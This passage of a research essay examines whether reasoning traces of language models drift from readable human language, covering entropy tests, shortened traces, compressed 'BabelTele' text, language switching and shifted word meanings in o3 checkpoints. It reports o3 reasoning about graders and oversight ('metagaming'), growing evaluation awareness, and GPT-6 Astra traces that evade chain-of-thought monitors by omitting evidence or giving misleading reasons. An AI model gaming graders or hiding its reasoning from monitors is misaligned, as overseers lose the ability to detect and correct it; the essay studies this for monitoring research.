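A contributor to LessWrong tried to test for compression across whole traces. If a model is under pressure to save tokens, the argument went, each token should carry more information, and the entropy of the traces should rise. Write $p_i$ for the share of token $i$ in the traces. The entropy, in bits per token, is

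$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is high when a model spreads its usage evenly over many tokens and low when it keeps returning to the same few.

The test compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One was trained with reinforcement learning and the other only with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Both received the same prompts and settings, except that the instruction-tuned version also had to be told to think before answering. The reinforcement-trained version's traces had about 0.7 bits less entropy, equivalent to shrinking a vocabulary of equally common tokens by nearly 40%. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B also had less entropy than its ordinary answers or text from its base model.

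This is evidence against compression, but the contributor rightly considered it weak, because the formula ignores the order of the tokens. A text that alternates "yes" and "no" a thousand times has an entropy of one bit per word, although anyone can predict the rest after the first few words. Similarly, a model that has memorised the Bible can recite it with high entropy by this measure, even though the model can predict every next word. Token frequencies therefore give only an upper limit on the information per token, and a text with a lower limit than another can still carry more information per token.

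The comparison texts also contain a lot of stylistic polish. A model writing for users varies its adjectives because variety reads well, which raises entropy without helping to solve the problem. If reinforcement learning removes this polish, entropy will fall even if the remaining reasoning is denser than before.

Dropping common words such as "the" should raise a text's entropy. Suppose a text has 10 bits of entropy per word and "the" makes up 6% of it. Deleting every "the" raises the entropy to about 10.3 bits, because the remaining words are more evenly spread. The lower figure for the Qwen traces therefore doesn't rule out dropped words, since a narrower vocabulary or constant repetition could have outweighed their effect. A higher figure wouldn't have proved compression either, because words picked at random from a dictionary have very high entropy but contain no reasoning.

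The contributor suggested that entropy might follow a J-shaped curve during training, falling at first as the model stops writing polished prose, then rising as it puts more reasoning into each token. If so, the Qwen models could be near the bottom of the curve. Testing this would take many checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run, and the contributor couldn't find a public model that offered them. The contributor also couldn't do a training run with enough pressure to produce the effect. Comparing two finished models isn't enough to distinguish a J-shaped curve from a steady decline.

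### Shorter traces without shorthand

A model can also save many tokens while writing in full sentences, by checking its work less and repeating itself less. *ExpThink* (2026) used reinforcement learning to shorten traces and counted words that signal hesitation or a change of course, such as "but", "wait" and "hmm". These words fell by 78.8%, while the number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, from an average of 218 to 81, and accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. Much of the fall in hesitation words reflects the shorter traces, since the words became only a little over 40% rarer per step. "But" and "however" are also function words, so a model that hesitates less will use a lower share of function words even if it still writes in full sentences.

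*Concise-9B* (2026) attributes a similar saving to text written after the model had settled on its answer. Concise-9B, a model trained to reason briefly, used 8,229 tokens per trace on difficult problems, against 12,643 for Qwen3.5-9B. The text after the answer shrank from 7,506 tokens to 3,692, which would account for about 86% of the saving. The true share may be lower, because the method treated some traces as having no superfluous text, and Concise-9B had about twice as many such traces. The training also removed some useful reasoning. When both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer problems on the hard set and 15 fewer in competition mathematics.

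A crude length penalty can do far more damage. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its average response to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%.

Training went in that direction because the model's net score rose even though it got more answers wrong. At the start, the model earned an average of 0.539 points for correctness and lost 0.392 for length, for a net score of 0.147. At the end, it earned 0.356 and lost 0.147, for a net score of 0.209. (These figures leave out a term that discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.) Anyone who saw only the falling token count might have mistaken it for a sign of efficient shorthand.

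OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to combine several kinds of brevity. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning from four leading models on mathematics, science and programming problems. The companies hide the models' own traces, so this text may differ from them. Astra's text was the shortest and the hardest to compress with zlib, a standard program that shrinks files by finding repeated strings of characters.

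Unlike the entropy formula, zlib takes order into account, so a text that repeats whole phrases compresses well. But short texts tend to compress poorly whatever they contain, because zlib has less earlier text to match. Part of Astra's result could come from length alone, so the safest comparison would use passages of equal length.

The excerpts show more clearly what Astra leaves out. To confirm that 101 times 4,161 is 420,261, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out the multiplication in two stages, while Astra wrote "verify420261 /1014161 yes," with no space between the divisor 101 and the quotient 4161. Astra can also omit a step in the reasoning, which a measure of clipped grammar would not detect. In a chemistry problem, it added up a molecule's valence electrons as 48 + 18 + 36 without saying how many each atom contributes. The other two models in the comparison included those numbers.

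Luo and colleagues also mapped each solution as a branching tree. The median mathematics solution had 27 nodes for Astra, 60 for Sol and 96 for Claude Opus 4.8, although the trees were about equally deep. So Astra explored fewer alternatives and wrote less about each. Weaker models got less out of its reasoning than stronger models did, which hints that brevity can limit who understands a trace, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the missing steps.

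OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the models' traces caught less with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence. Some traces were empty or nearly so. On three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. We would expect the gap to persist if strange wording were the main obstacle. It did persist on two other environments, but there Astra gave plausible independent reasons for answers that something else had influenced, which may be misleading but isn't shorthand.

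### Text that models can read and people can't

Language models can, however, write compressed text when asked. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to shorten documents without worrying about human readers. The models produced dense strings of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages, which the researchers call BabelTele. In the study's best-known result, the text kept 99.5% of its meaning at 27.9% of its original length.

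BabelTele is far from ordinary English. Zhu and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the next token poorly. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 9.6 on the original texts, 11.3 on plain summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. The originals therefore had about 3.3 bits per token and BabelTele about 7.5. Perplexity takes the preceding words into account, so it avoids the main flaw in the Qwen test, but nonsense also has a high perplexity. A question-answering test on ten long texts provides evidence that BabelTele isn't nonsense. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate with BabelTele, although university students did worse with it than with the originals.

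DeepSeek understood GPT-5.4's BabelTele better than its own, so BabelTele is not a private language in the sense of one that only its writer understands. On one set of questions, DeepSeek answered 94.4% correctly from the original documents, 90.2% from GPT-5.4's BabelTele and 78.5% from its own. GPT-5.4 generally compressed less aggressively than the other models, which must have helped its readers. Text from Kimi, another Chinese model, was the hardest to use, and DeepSeek's score with it fell to 69.6%.

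Zhu and colleagues also found that the more the text was compressed, the longer the trace the reading model generally wrote before answering. The same was true of summaries and LLMLingua-2. A model that compresses its own trace might likewise have to write more later in that trace, when it unpacks its notes.

The study tested what models can do when asked to compress documents. It did not look at reasoning or apply a length penalty, but its results can be compared with reasoning traces. Models that set out to compress text cut it to about a quarter of its length, whereas the abbreviations in the DeepSeek V3.2 passage made it three tokens longer.

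### Switches of language

BabelTele borrows words from other languages deliberately, but some models do so in their traces without being asked. 1a3orn found that DeepSeek V3.2 occasionally used 至少 ("at least") in the middle of English reasoning, and that the word made sense in context. A Chinese word can take fewer tokens than its English equivalent, so switching could be shorthand, or it could be an accident of training on two languages.

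The easiest measure is the share of tokens in a non-Latin script. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives figures from Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release. The share was 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex (about one token in 180), 0.016% for GPT-5 (about one in 6,000) and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words were often coherent substitutes for English ones.

Foreign words were also more frequent where the reasoning had broken down into loops, so these loops may account for some of the 34-fold difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5. Counting the traces that contain a foreign word would help, as it does with "vantage".

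Counting non-Latin characters can make a physics trace full of θ and π look multilingual unless the analyst excludes mathematical symbols. It also misses switches into Spanish or French, which use the Latin alphabet. A better method is to identify the language of each word or sentence and compare it with the language of the question. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this separately for the trace and the answer, across eight languages. Separate checks are useful because a model can reason in one language and answer in another, and users who see only the answer can't tell.

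DeepSeek ran into the problem early. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it example traces. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a language-consistency reward:

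$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

If a model answers an English question with a 1,000-word trace that includes 50 Chinese words, the trace gets a consistency reward of 0.95. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, so those 50 words lower the total by 0.05. In a 5,000-word trace, a single Chinese word lowers it by only 0.0002. If V3.2's consistency reward works roughly the same way, it isn't surprising that an occasional 至少 ("at least") still appears.

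The language consistency reward has no effect on other kinds of strange writing. "Linter complaining" scores a perfect 1, and so would "disclaim disclaim vantage", because every word is English. A developer can therefore report high language consistency even if nobody can understand what the model writes.

DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model with and without it. Consistency gradually declined over training without the reward but held steady with it. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, and the one with the reward did slightly worse in programming.

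That small loss may mean that mixing languages helps a model think, but it was measured in one small model and could have other causes. Any second reward competes with the first. 1a3orn's explanation also fits. If a model has learned to solve problems by imitating the notes of people who switch between Chinese and English, a penalty on switching will push it away from those notes, and it may do worse even if the switching itself contributes nothing.

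A typing error gives this explanation some support. In one trace, the Chinese phrase 也不知到 appeared instead of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it must have picked up the error from people who do. 1a3orn saw only a few mistakes of this kind, and they could have come from any casual writing, not necessarily from worked problems. But they are hard to explain as compression, because the wrong phrase is as long as the right one.

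## Familiar words with new meanings

When a model regularly uses a word in a sense it doesn't have in ordinary text, the change usually isn't visible on the page, unlike clipped grammar or stray Chinese characters.

Sullivan and Koller print a trace in which a small Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could just as well be an ordinary mistake. We would need many traces showing that the model regularly makes this substitution before we could call it a new meaning.

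A list of over-represented words can't detect a word whose meaning changes while its frequency stays the same. Suppose a model writes "reward" 50 times per million words at both an early and a late checkpoint. At the early checkpoint, the word always means a prize in a story the model was given, and at the late one it always means the model's own training score. The frequency ratio is 1 and $G^2$ is 0, so the list would not include the word.

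In an extreme case that Sullivan and Koller describe, the traces don't change at all. On a task that people usually get wrong, ordinary human reasoning leads to wrong answers. If a model learned to answer correctly but still wrote out the ordinary human reasoning, they argue, the text must have drifted from its original meaning. (The model might also be ignoring the text.)

They also point to older experiments in which word meanings shifted as language models learned to play referential games. In these games, one player describes an item and another has to pick it out, so the researchers know what each description refers to. Reasoning traces don't include that information, so someone has to work out from context what each word refers to.

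### OpenAI's analysis of o3's checkpoints

The best evidence of shifted meanings comes from OpenAI's analysis of o3, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya published in March 2026. Its main subject is "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a test. They looked closely at five tests:

- a treatment plant's log, which the model has a motive to falsify
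- a programming task that is impossible to complete
- a quiz on which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model
- a survey about the model's wishes, with a copy of the answers going to a safety board
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate

They tracked how often four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", referred to something outside the story. A scoreboard showing the points in the prisoner's dilemma would be inside the story, while one on which somebody records how o3 did on the test would be outside it. All four words started out rare and became more common over the capabilities training, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

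o3 also came to think about oversight more, which could explain part of this. Over the same stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that thinks more about graders will use "reward" more often, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. This probably explains the whole rise in "reward", which is the standard machine learning term for what graders give out. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, since few people would call a grader an aggregator.

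"Redwood", which o3 used so often in these tests, is a stranger case. GPT-5 showed a similar habit. OpenAI quotes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to groups such as Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests that the model may not have been wrong, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, much as British people say "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner.

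o3 also wrote "Redwood" in connection with mine safety and a pharmaceutical quality bot, mostly while recalling supposedly similar tasks that it may have made up. An AI safety organisation has little to do with mines, which favours the general meaning. But o3 could also have been crediting an imaginary test about a mine to the real organisation. Grammar might help to decide, because "Redwood wrote this" treats the word as a name and "a typical Redwood" treats it as a common noun. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

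A sensible interpretation of an odd phrase can come mostly from the words around it. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a trace about reusing existing solutions written in the programming language Rust. The model wrote that some of them "may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions" (a crate is a package of Rust code). METR takes "code illusions" to mean a potentially invalid solution. That is reasonable, but the sentence already contains "invalid", and we would understand it in much the same way if an unrelated word replaced "illusions".

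### Labelling what a word refers to

A more systematic check compares how two checkpoints use a suspicious word. The analyst gives both checkpoints the same prompts, samples uses of the word, and has people or a language model label what the word refers to in each use. Taking at most one use from each trace prevents a trace that repeats the word in a loop from dominating the sample. The labellers need to see a good stretch of the surrounding text, but they should not know which checkpoint produced it.

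The labels should be coarse. o3 sometimes used both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same trace, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Labellers who had to decide whether a "scoreboard" belonged to an evaluator or a trainer would often be guessing. They could more easily decide whether it was inside or outside the story.

Labellers also need a category for uses they can't classify. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a comment from the research team warns that o3's traces often fit many mutually exclusive accounts of why the model acted as it did. One excerpt in that discussion contains the phrase "But overshadow parted illusions", followed by a colon and a clear objection. "Illusions" may not refer to anything in that phrase, so labellers shouldn't have to assign it a meaning.

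Here is an invented result for "scoreboard". The early sample is smaller because the model seldom used the word then.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per million words | 4 | 60 |
| Uses labelled | 40 | 100 |
| Inside the story | 30 | 32 |
| Outside the story | 6 | 60 |
| Can't tell | 4 | 8 |

The share of uses that refer outside the story rises from 15% to 60%. To see whether chance could explain this, write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sample sizes, and $p$ for the share in both samples together, which is 66 out of 140:

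$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.45}{0.093} \approx 4.8$$

If the true share had stayed the same, a difference this large would turn up about once in 700,000 tries. Even if all four doubtful early cases referred outside the story and all eight doubtful late ones didn't, the share would still rise from 25% to 60%.

The labels themselves may be unreliable, so a second person should label the same uses independently. Suppose the table shows the first person's labels. The second says "outside" for 70 of the 140 uses, against the first's 66, and they agree on 124 about whether the answer is "outside" or something else. That is 89% agreement, but two people who guessed at those rates would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement we would expect by chance,

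$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.886 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.77$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.77 is fairly good.

A language model can label sentences with a good kappa and still get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used a small model to judge whether sentences in traces revised an earlier step, then compared its labels with those of human experts on 60 sentences. Kappa was 0.64, but revisions fell from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% over training by the model's labels and rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels. The model had labelled far too many sentences as revisions at the early checkpoint. A second model, with a kappa of 0.71, got the direction right. Calculating agreement separately for each checkpoint is therefore worthwhile, because errors distort the trend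 much more when they differ between checkpoints.

None of this shows whether a word has gained a new meaning or the model has started discussing a new subject. To find out, we can check which words the model uses for a given thing. Labellers could collect 100 passages from each checkpoint in which the model discusses an outside grader, without searching for "scoreboard". If the model calls the grader a "scoreboard" in 2 of the early passages and 30 of the late ones, its vocabulary has changed. If the figure is 2 both times, the model has only started to talk about graders more. OpenAI's published analysis starts with words and identifies what they refer to, and counting in the other direction would be a useful addition.

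### Automatic methods from the study of word history

Labelling only works once we know which words to label. A program that shortlisted candidates would save much of the manual review that OpenAI needed to find "watchers" and the other words.

Linguists have built programs that search historical texts for words whose meanings have changed, like "broadcast", which once meant scattering seed. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) divides the task into three steps: judging how similar the uses of a word are, grouping them into senses, and measuring how the senses change over time. Many programs skip the grouping and calculate only an overall amount of change.

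The simplest approach is to count which words appear near a given word at different checkpoints. If "scoreboard" tends to appear near "team" and "points" at an early checkpoint, and near "hidden" and "penalise" at a late one, somebody should read the passages. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can measure how much the neighbouring words differ between the two checkpoints.

Another approach represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the word's neighbours. *OP-IMS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020), whose subtitle declares that this older method "still rocks", learns one set of vectors for each period. The two sets point in unrelated directions at first, so the program rotates one to match the other as closely as it can. It then compares a word's early vector $u$ with its late vector $v$:

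$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The method needs many examples from both periods, but o3 rarely used "watchers" early in training, so the word's early vector would be mostly noise.

Newer methods use a language model to produce a separate vector for each use of a word, based on the sentence around it. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) is an early example. These methods can group similar vectors into clusters and compare how common each cluster is in the two periods. Other work, including *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021), tests whether such a difference is more than chance.

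*Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings* (2023) presents a version that is easier for people to check. It hides the word and uses a language model to predict the most likely replacements. If "watchers" is hidden in "the watchers might check", the predictions could be "guards" in one set of traces and "graders" in another, so a reader can easily see that the word is being used differently. But a model trained on ordinary text may keep predicting "guards" if nothing in the passage suggests a grader.

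Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, found that methods that represent each use of a word as a vector often give high change scores to words whose meaning hasn't changed. This happens because a shift in the contexts where a word appears can register as a new sense. Reasoning traces would often cause this error. For example, if a model moved from geometry problems to programming, many of its words would appear to have changed meaning.

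Kou and colleagues seem to have published the only application of these methods to traces, a study of the word "wait". They used checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open-weight model, from a run in which reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. They clustered the uses of "wait" and found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.05 between the base model and the final checkpoint. The divergence between two random halves of the base model's uses was only 0.002, so the change was about 25 times the noise.

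That looks like strong evidence of a new meaning, but another of their tests suggests otherwise. They gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences.

| | Base model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |

In the base model, "wait" was 2.4 times as likely after an error as after correct steps, and at the end of training it was 2.9 times as likely. It still signals that something may be wrong, slightly better than before. But the sentences it begins shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1 on average, and the model dropped the comma after it much more often. Vectors pick up differences like these, so the divergence of 0.05 may largely reflect style. The word's use also changed somewhat, since the late model also wrote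 "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", where nothing needed correcting.

A similar experiment might work for "watchers". Researchers could run two versions of the same scenario, telling the model in one that a reviewer will read its work and in the other that nobody will. If "watchers" means overseers, the word's frequency should differ between the versions. That difference would be evidence of its meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trace.

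### Two readings of "Myself"

o3 often writes "Myself", with a capital letter, where English would have "I". OpenAI's models write their reasoning in one channel, called the analysis channel, and their answer to the user in another. Schoen thinks "Myself" is a fairly consistent name for whoever writes in the analysis channel, as opposed to ChatGPT, who answers the user. If so, it is a new meaning and a useful one, since English has no pronoun for the part of oneself that is thinking.

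The best published support is a line from the quiz test, "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal". Schoen has also quoted a long passage in which o3 discusses ChatGPT as if it were somebody else and tries to predict its answer. But o3 calls itself "I" and "we" there, so the passage supports a distinction between the writer and ChatGPT without showing that "Myself" marks it. Schoen says the clearest examples come from the prisoner's dilemma, from which the team could release only a few traces. He also notes that every system prompt begins by telling the model it is ChatGPT, which complicates the interpretation.

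Another participant in the discussion had the same idea when he first saw the word, then grew less sure. In every example he had seen, "Myself" either appeared in a stretch of nonsense or could be replaced by "I" or "we". In "Myself want to pass", from the survey test, "I" would work. The quiz trace also fits poorly with Schoen's reading, because it has "Myself as ChatGPT" soon after "Myself (analysis channel)", and a name that separates the writer from ChatGPT shouldn't apply to both.

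The published excerpts fit better with "Myself" being just an odd way to write "I", but there are few of them. Anyone with enough traces could test this by hiding each "I" and "Myself" and asking readers to guess which word was there. If "Myself" is only a substitute for "I", readers should do no better than chance, as long as the sample balances factors such as position in the sentence. If "Myself" names the writer of the trace, it should appear more often in passages about private reasoning and less often in passages about what to tell the user.

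### How far the meanings have moved

1a3orn accepts that models may give words slightly more formal meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but doesn't think this is significant. He says bored nine-year-olds can invent a stranger code in five minutes, and that new jargon isn't a new language. Schoen replied that nobody was claiming o3 had invented a language, and that "slightly more formal meanings" doesn't describe what the checkpoints show. They disagree in part about whether training produces such drift by default, which can't be determined from the o3 words alone.

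1a3orn has a point about "watchers". The word keeps its ordinary meaning of people who watch, and a reader who knows that the model is in a test will probably guess who they are. The meaning of "scoreboard" changes only slightly, from the place where a score appears to whoever keeps it. "Redwood" supports Schoen, if OpenAI is right that it refers to tests in general, because neither the tree nor even the organisation of that name would suggest that meaning to a reader.

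Even a small change in a word's meaning can mislead a monitor. In the prisoner's dilemma, "the scoreboard may penalise this" sounds like a remark about the rules of the game. If "the scoreboard" means o3's grader, the words are evidence that the model is choosing its moves to please an overseer. "Redwood" is further from its ordinary meaning but may be less misleading, because a reader is likely to notice a mention of an AI safety organisation in a story about a mine.

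Researchers could measure the gap by giving some monitors a glossary of o3's terms along with the traces and others only the traces, then comparing how much misbehaviour each group catches. If the glossary made no difference, 1a3orn's view would seem more plausible. However, the glossary might need rewriting for every new model. Sullivan and Koller trained small models several times from the same starting point on the same problems, and in two of the three model families they found signs that the language had drifted differently in each run.

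## Distance from human language and legibility to an outside reader

A glossary would help a reader understand one model's "watchers" and "scoreboard", but it wouldn't measure how far the model's language as a whole has moved from human language. To measure that, we can calculate a distance between what the model writes and what people would write, or give its traces to another reader and see how much that reader learns from them. Sullivan and Koller use a distance in their theorems and readers in their experiment.

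### Language drift as a distance

Sullivan and Koller define language drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, applied to whole traces and answers instead of single words. Write $P(z, y \mid x)$ for the probability that a person given prompt $x$ would write trace $z$ and answer $y$, and $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ for the model's probability of doing the same. Drift is the average divergence over the prompts people write:

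$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The paper treats $P$ as fixed but unknown, because nobody can calculate it. It also assumes that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability.

The order of the two distributions matters. This divergence grows when the model rarely produces text that people write, and it depends little on what the model writes instead. Suppose people solve a problem in two clear ways, A and B, equally often. A model that uses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time has a divergence of 2.3 bits. If it uses B once in a million attempts, the divergence is 9 bits, and if it never uses B, the divergence is infinite, even though every solution it writes is clear and is one that half of people would have written. A model that writes exactly as people do half the time and produces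 pure gibberish the other half has a divergence of only 1 bit.

A large drift can therefore mean that a model has become strange, or just that it has become repetitive.

### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller count any series of checkpoints as outcome-based training if the expected reward never falls. To prove that drift can grow without limit, they start from any model and imagine a second one that responds to each prompt with the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. They mix the two models, giving the second a weight of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The expected reward can't fall, because the second model earns the highest reward possible. The probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, and because people sometimes write those traces, the drift goes to infinity.

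The proof doesn't depend on the chosen trace being strange. If the imaginary model always wrote the clearest textbook solution, the reward would still rise and the drift would still go to infinity. The proof also doesn't involve gradients or training steps, so it can't predict what a real training run would do.

For supervised fine-tuning, the condition is that the model's average loss on text from the training distribution must never rise above its starting value. Because there are finitely many possible texts, there is a largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the training distribution produces it. Any text that people write must therefore also appear sometimes in the training distribution. If the model gave such a text almost no probability, its average loss would rise above the starting value, which the condition forbids. This limits how far the model can drift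 from human language.

That ceiling may be too high to matter, because it grows with the largest ratio, and the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the training distribution gives each token of a 200-token human solution half the probability that people give it, the ratio for the whole solution is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. Real fine-tuning also uses a limited set of examples, and a model that memorised them could give almost no probability to anything else. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run, because the theorems compare only the worst case for each method.

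According to the remaining theorem, which sounds the most worrying, loosening any cap a developer puts on drift would allow a higher reward. The proof has four steps.

1. The model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so this perfect model has infinite drift and lies outside every cap.
2. Take the best model inside some cap and mix in a little of the perfect one. The reward goes up.
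3. The mixture can't lie inside the cap, because we started with the best model there.
4. A looser cap that includes the mixture therefore allows a higher reward.

The drift in this proof comes from getting rid of wrong answers, so it does not by itself support Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that developers may be unable to make traces easier to monitor without losing performance. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it produces their mistaken solutions less often. A reader could follow every one of the model's traces, but its drift would be 0.21 bits if it were wrong 1% of the time, 0.53 bits if it were wrong 0.1% of the time, and infinite if it were never wrong.

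They concede that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. They argue that this is still language drift, because a faulty human argument that now leads to a correct answer must have changed in meaning. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model like ours, which drops the faulty argument along with the wrong answer.

The result also depends on the order of the distributions. If we swap them, the divergence measures how unlikely people would be to write what the model writes. A model that wrote only people's correct solutions would then have a drift of 0.15 bits and a perfect reward, so any looser cap would not reduce the achievable reward. Even with the original order, the theorem does not establish how much a given cap reduces the reward, and for some tasks the reduction could be tiny. The theorems therefore do not show that traces must become unreadable.

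### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Sullivan and Koller can't calculate the drift of a real model, so their experiment measures legibility instead. They trained three small base models, which had learned only to continue text, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each model had five reinforcement learning runs and five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, 30 runs in all.

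They then cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer. These readers saw the partial trace but not the question. A guess counted if it matched the original model's answer, correct or not. Each legibility figure in the table is the area under a curve of the differences between traces from reinforcement learning and traces from fine-tuning at the ten cuts. A negative figure means that readers did worse with the reinforcement learning traces.

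| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Relative legibility, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Relative legibility, checkpoints of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to read during reinforcement learning, but Qwen's didn't. These gaps in legibility remain when the checkpoints are about equally accurate, so differences in accuracy don't explain them.

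The size of the gaps is harder to tell. If the area is calculated with the trace running from 0 to 0.9, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of 27 percentage points. If each cut counts as one step, the average gap is under 3 points. The smaller figure seems more likely. On the first scale, one of the Qwen results below would be an average gap of 62 points, which seems too large because readers can seldom guess an answer from the first half of any trace.

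The printed examples are mild. To take 2 jewels from 25, the fine-tuned Llama wrote "25 - 2 = 23" and the reinforcement-trained one wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A reader who saw only "2 - 25 =" might well guess minus 23. In one problem, the reinforcement-trained Gemma used "Total" for the number of fish sausages, then added the chicken sausages to get the real total. Either example could be a new habit of wording or just a mistake by a very small model.

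Differences in layout can also affect the test's score. The fine-tuned models had learned GSM8K's short lines, most of which end in a calculation, while the reinforcement-trained Llama often restated the question or repeated a result in another sentence. A cut at 70% therefore falls at a different stage of the reasoning in the two kinds of trace, which could raise or lower the score even if their sentences are equally clear.

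### Does drift need a new kind of task?

To explain the exception, Sullivan and Koller say they expect little drift when a model can earn more reward just by doing more often what it already does occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. On a task that is new to the model, it has to find new behaviour, and it may pick up new ways of writing as a side effect.

Before training, the models would answer a question, then invent another question and answer that too, and the scoring program took the last answer. In 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was correct but a later one replaced it, so about two-thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop after the first answer. A correct first answer was replaced in only 6% of cases for Llama and 2% for Gemma, so both had to learn more than when to stop.

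Other work supports this view of Qwen. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. (The same work found that longer training can also add a modest amount of real reasoning ability.)

But the same test might undermine the claim that GSM8K was new to Llama and Gemma. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained versions were ahead on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in every model family tested, including Llama. Sullivan and Koller judged novelty from one response per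 problem, so a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts would look unable to solve it.

The hypothesis also rests on Llama and Gemma drifting while Qwen didn't, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than novelty. Gemma had more to learn than Llama but drifted less. The proposed explanation is that rewards were so rare that training could hardly change the model. This is plausible, but it implies that drift should increase with novelty only up to a point, and three models are too few to locate that point.

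They repeated the guessing test, this time using the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers. Relative legibility was −0.17 for Llama, −0.09 for Gemma and +0.56 for Qwen. At similar accuracy, it was −0.15, −0.14 and +0.39. They conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, so even another run of the same model might not be able to monitor it. However, the fine-tuned runs had all copied the same worked solutions. This could also explain the negative scores, because it would make those runs good at reading one another even if the reinforcement-trained runs had hardly diverged.

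Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used very small models and a single dataset, that none of the traces was as garbled as the worst from leading models, and that they haven't yet tested the theorem about caps.

### Asking another model to grade the trace

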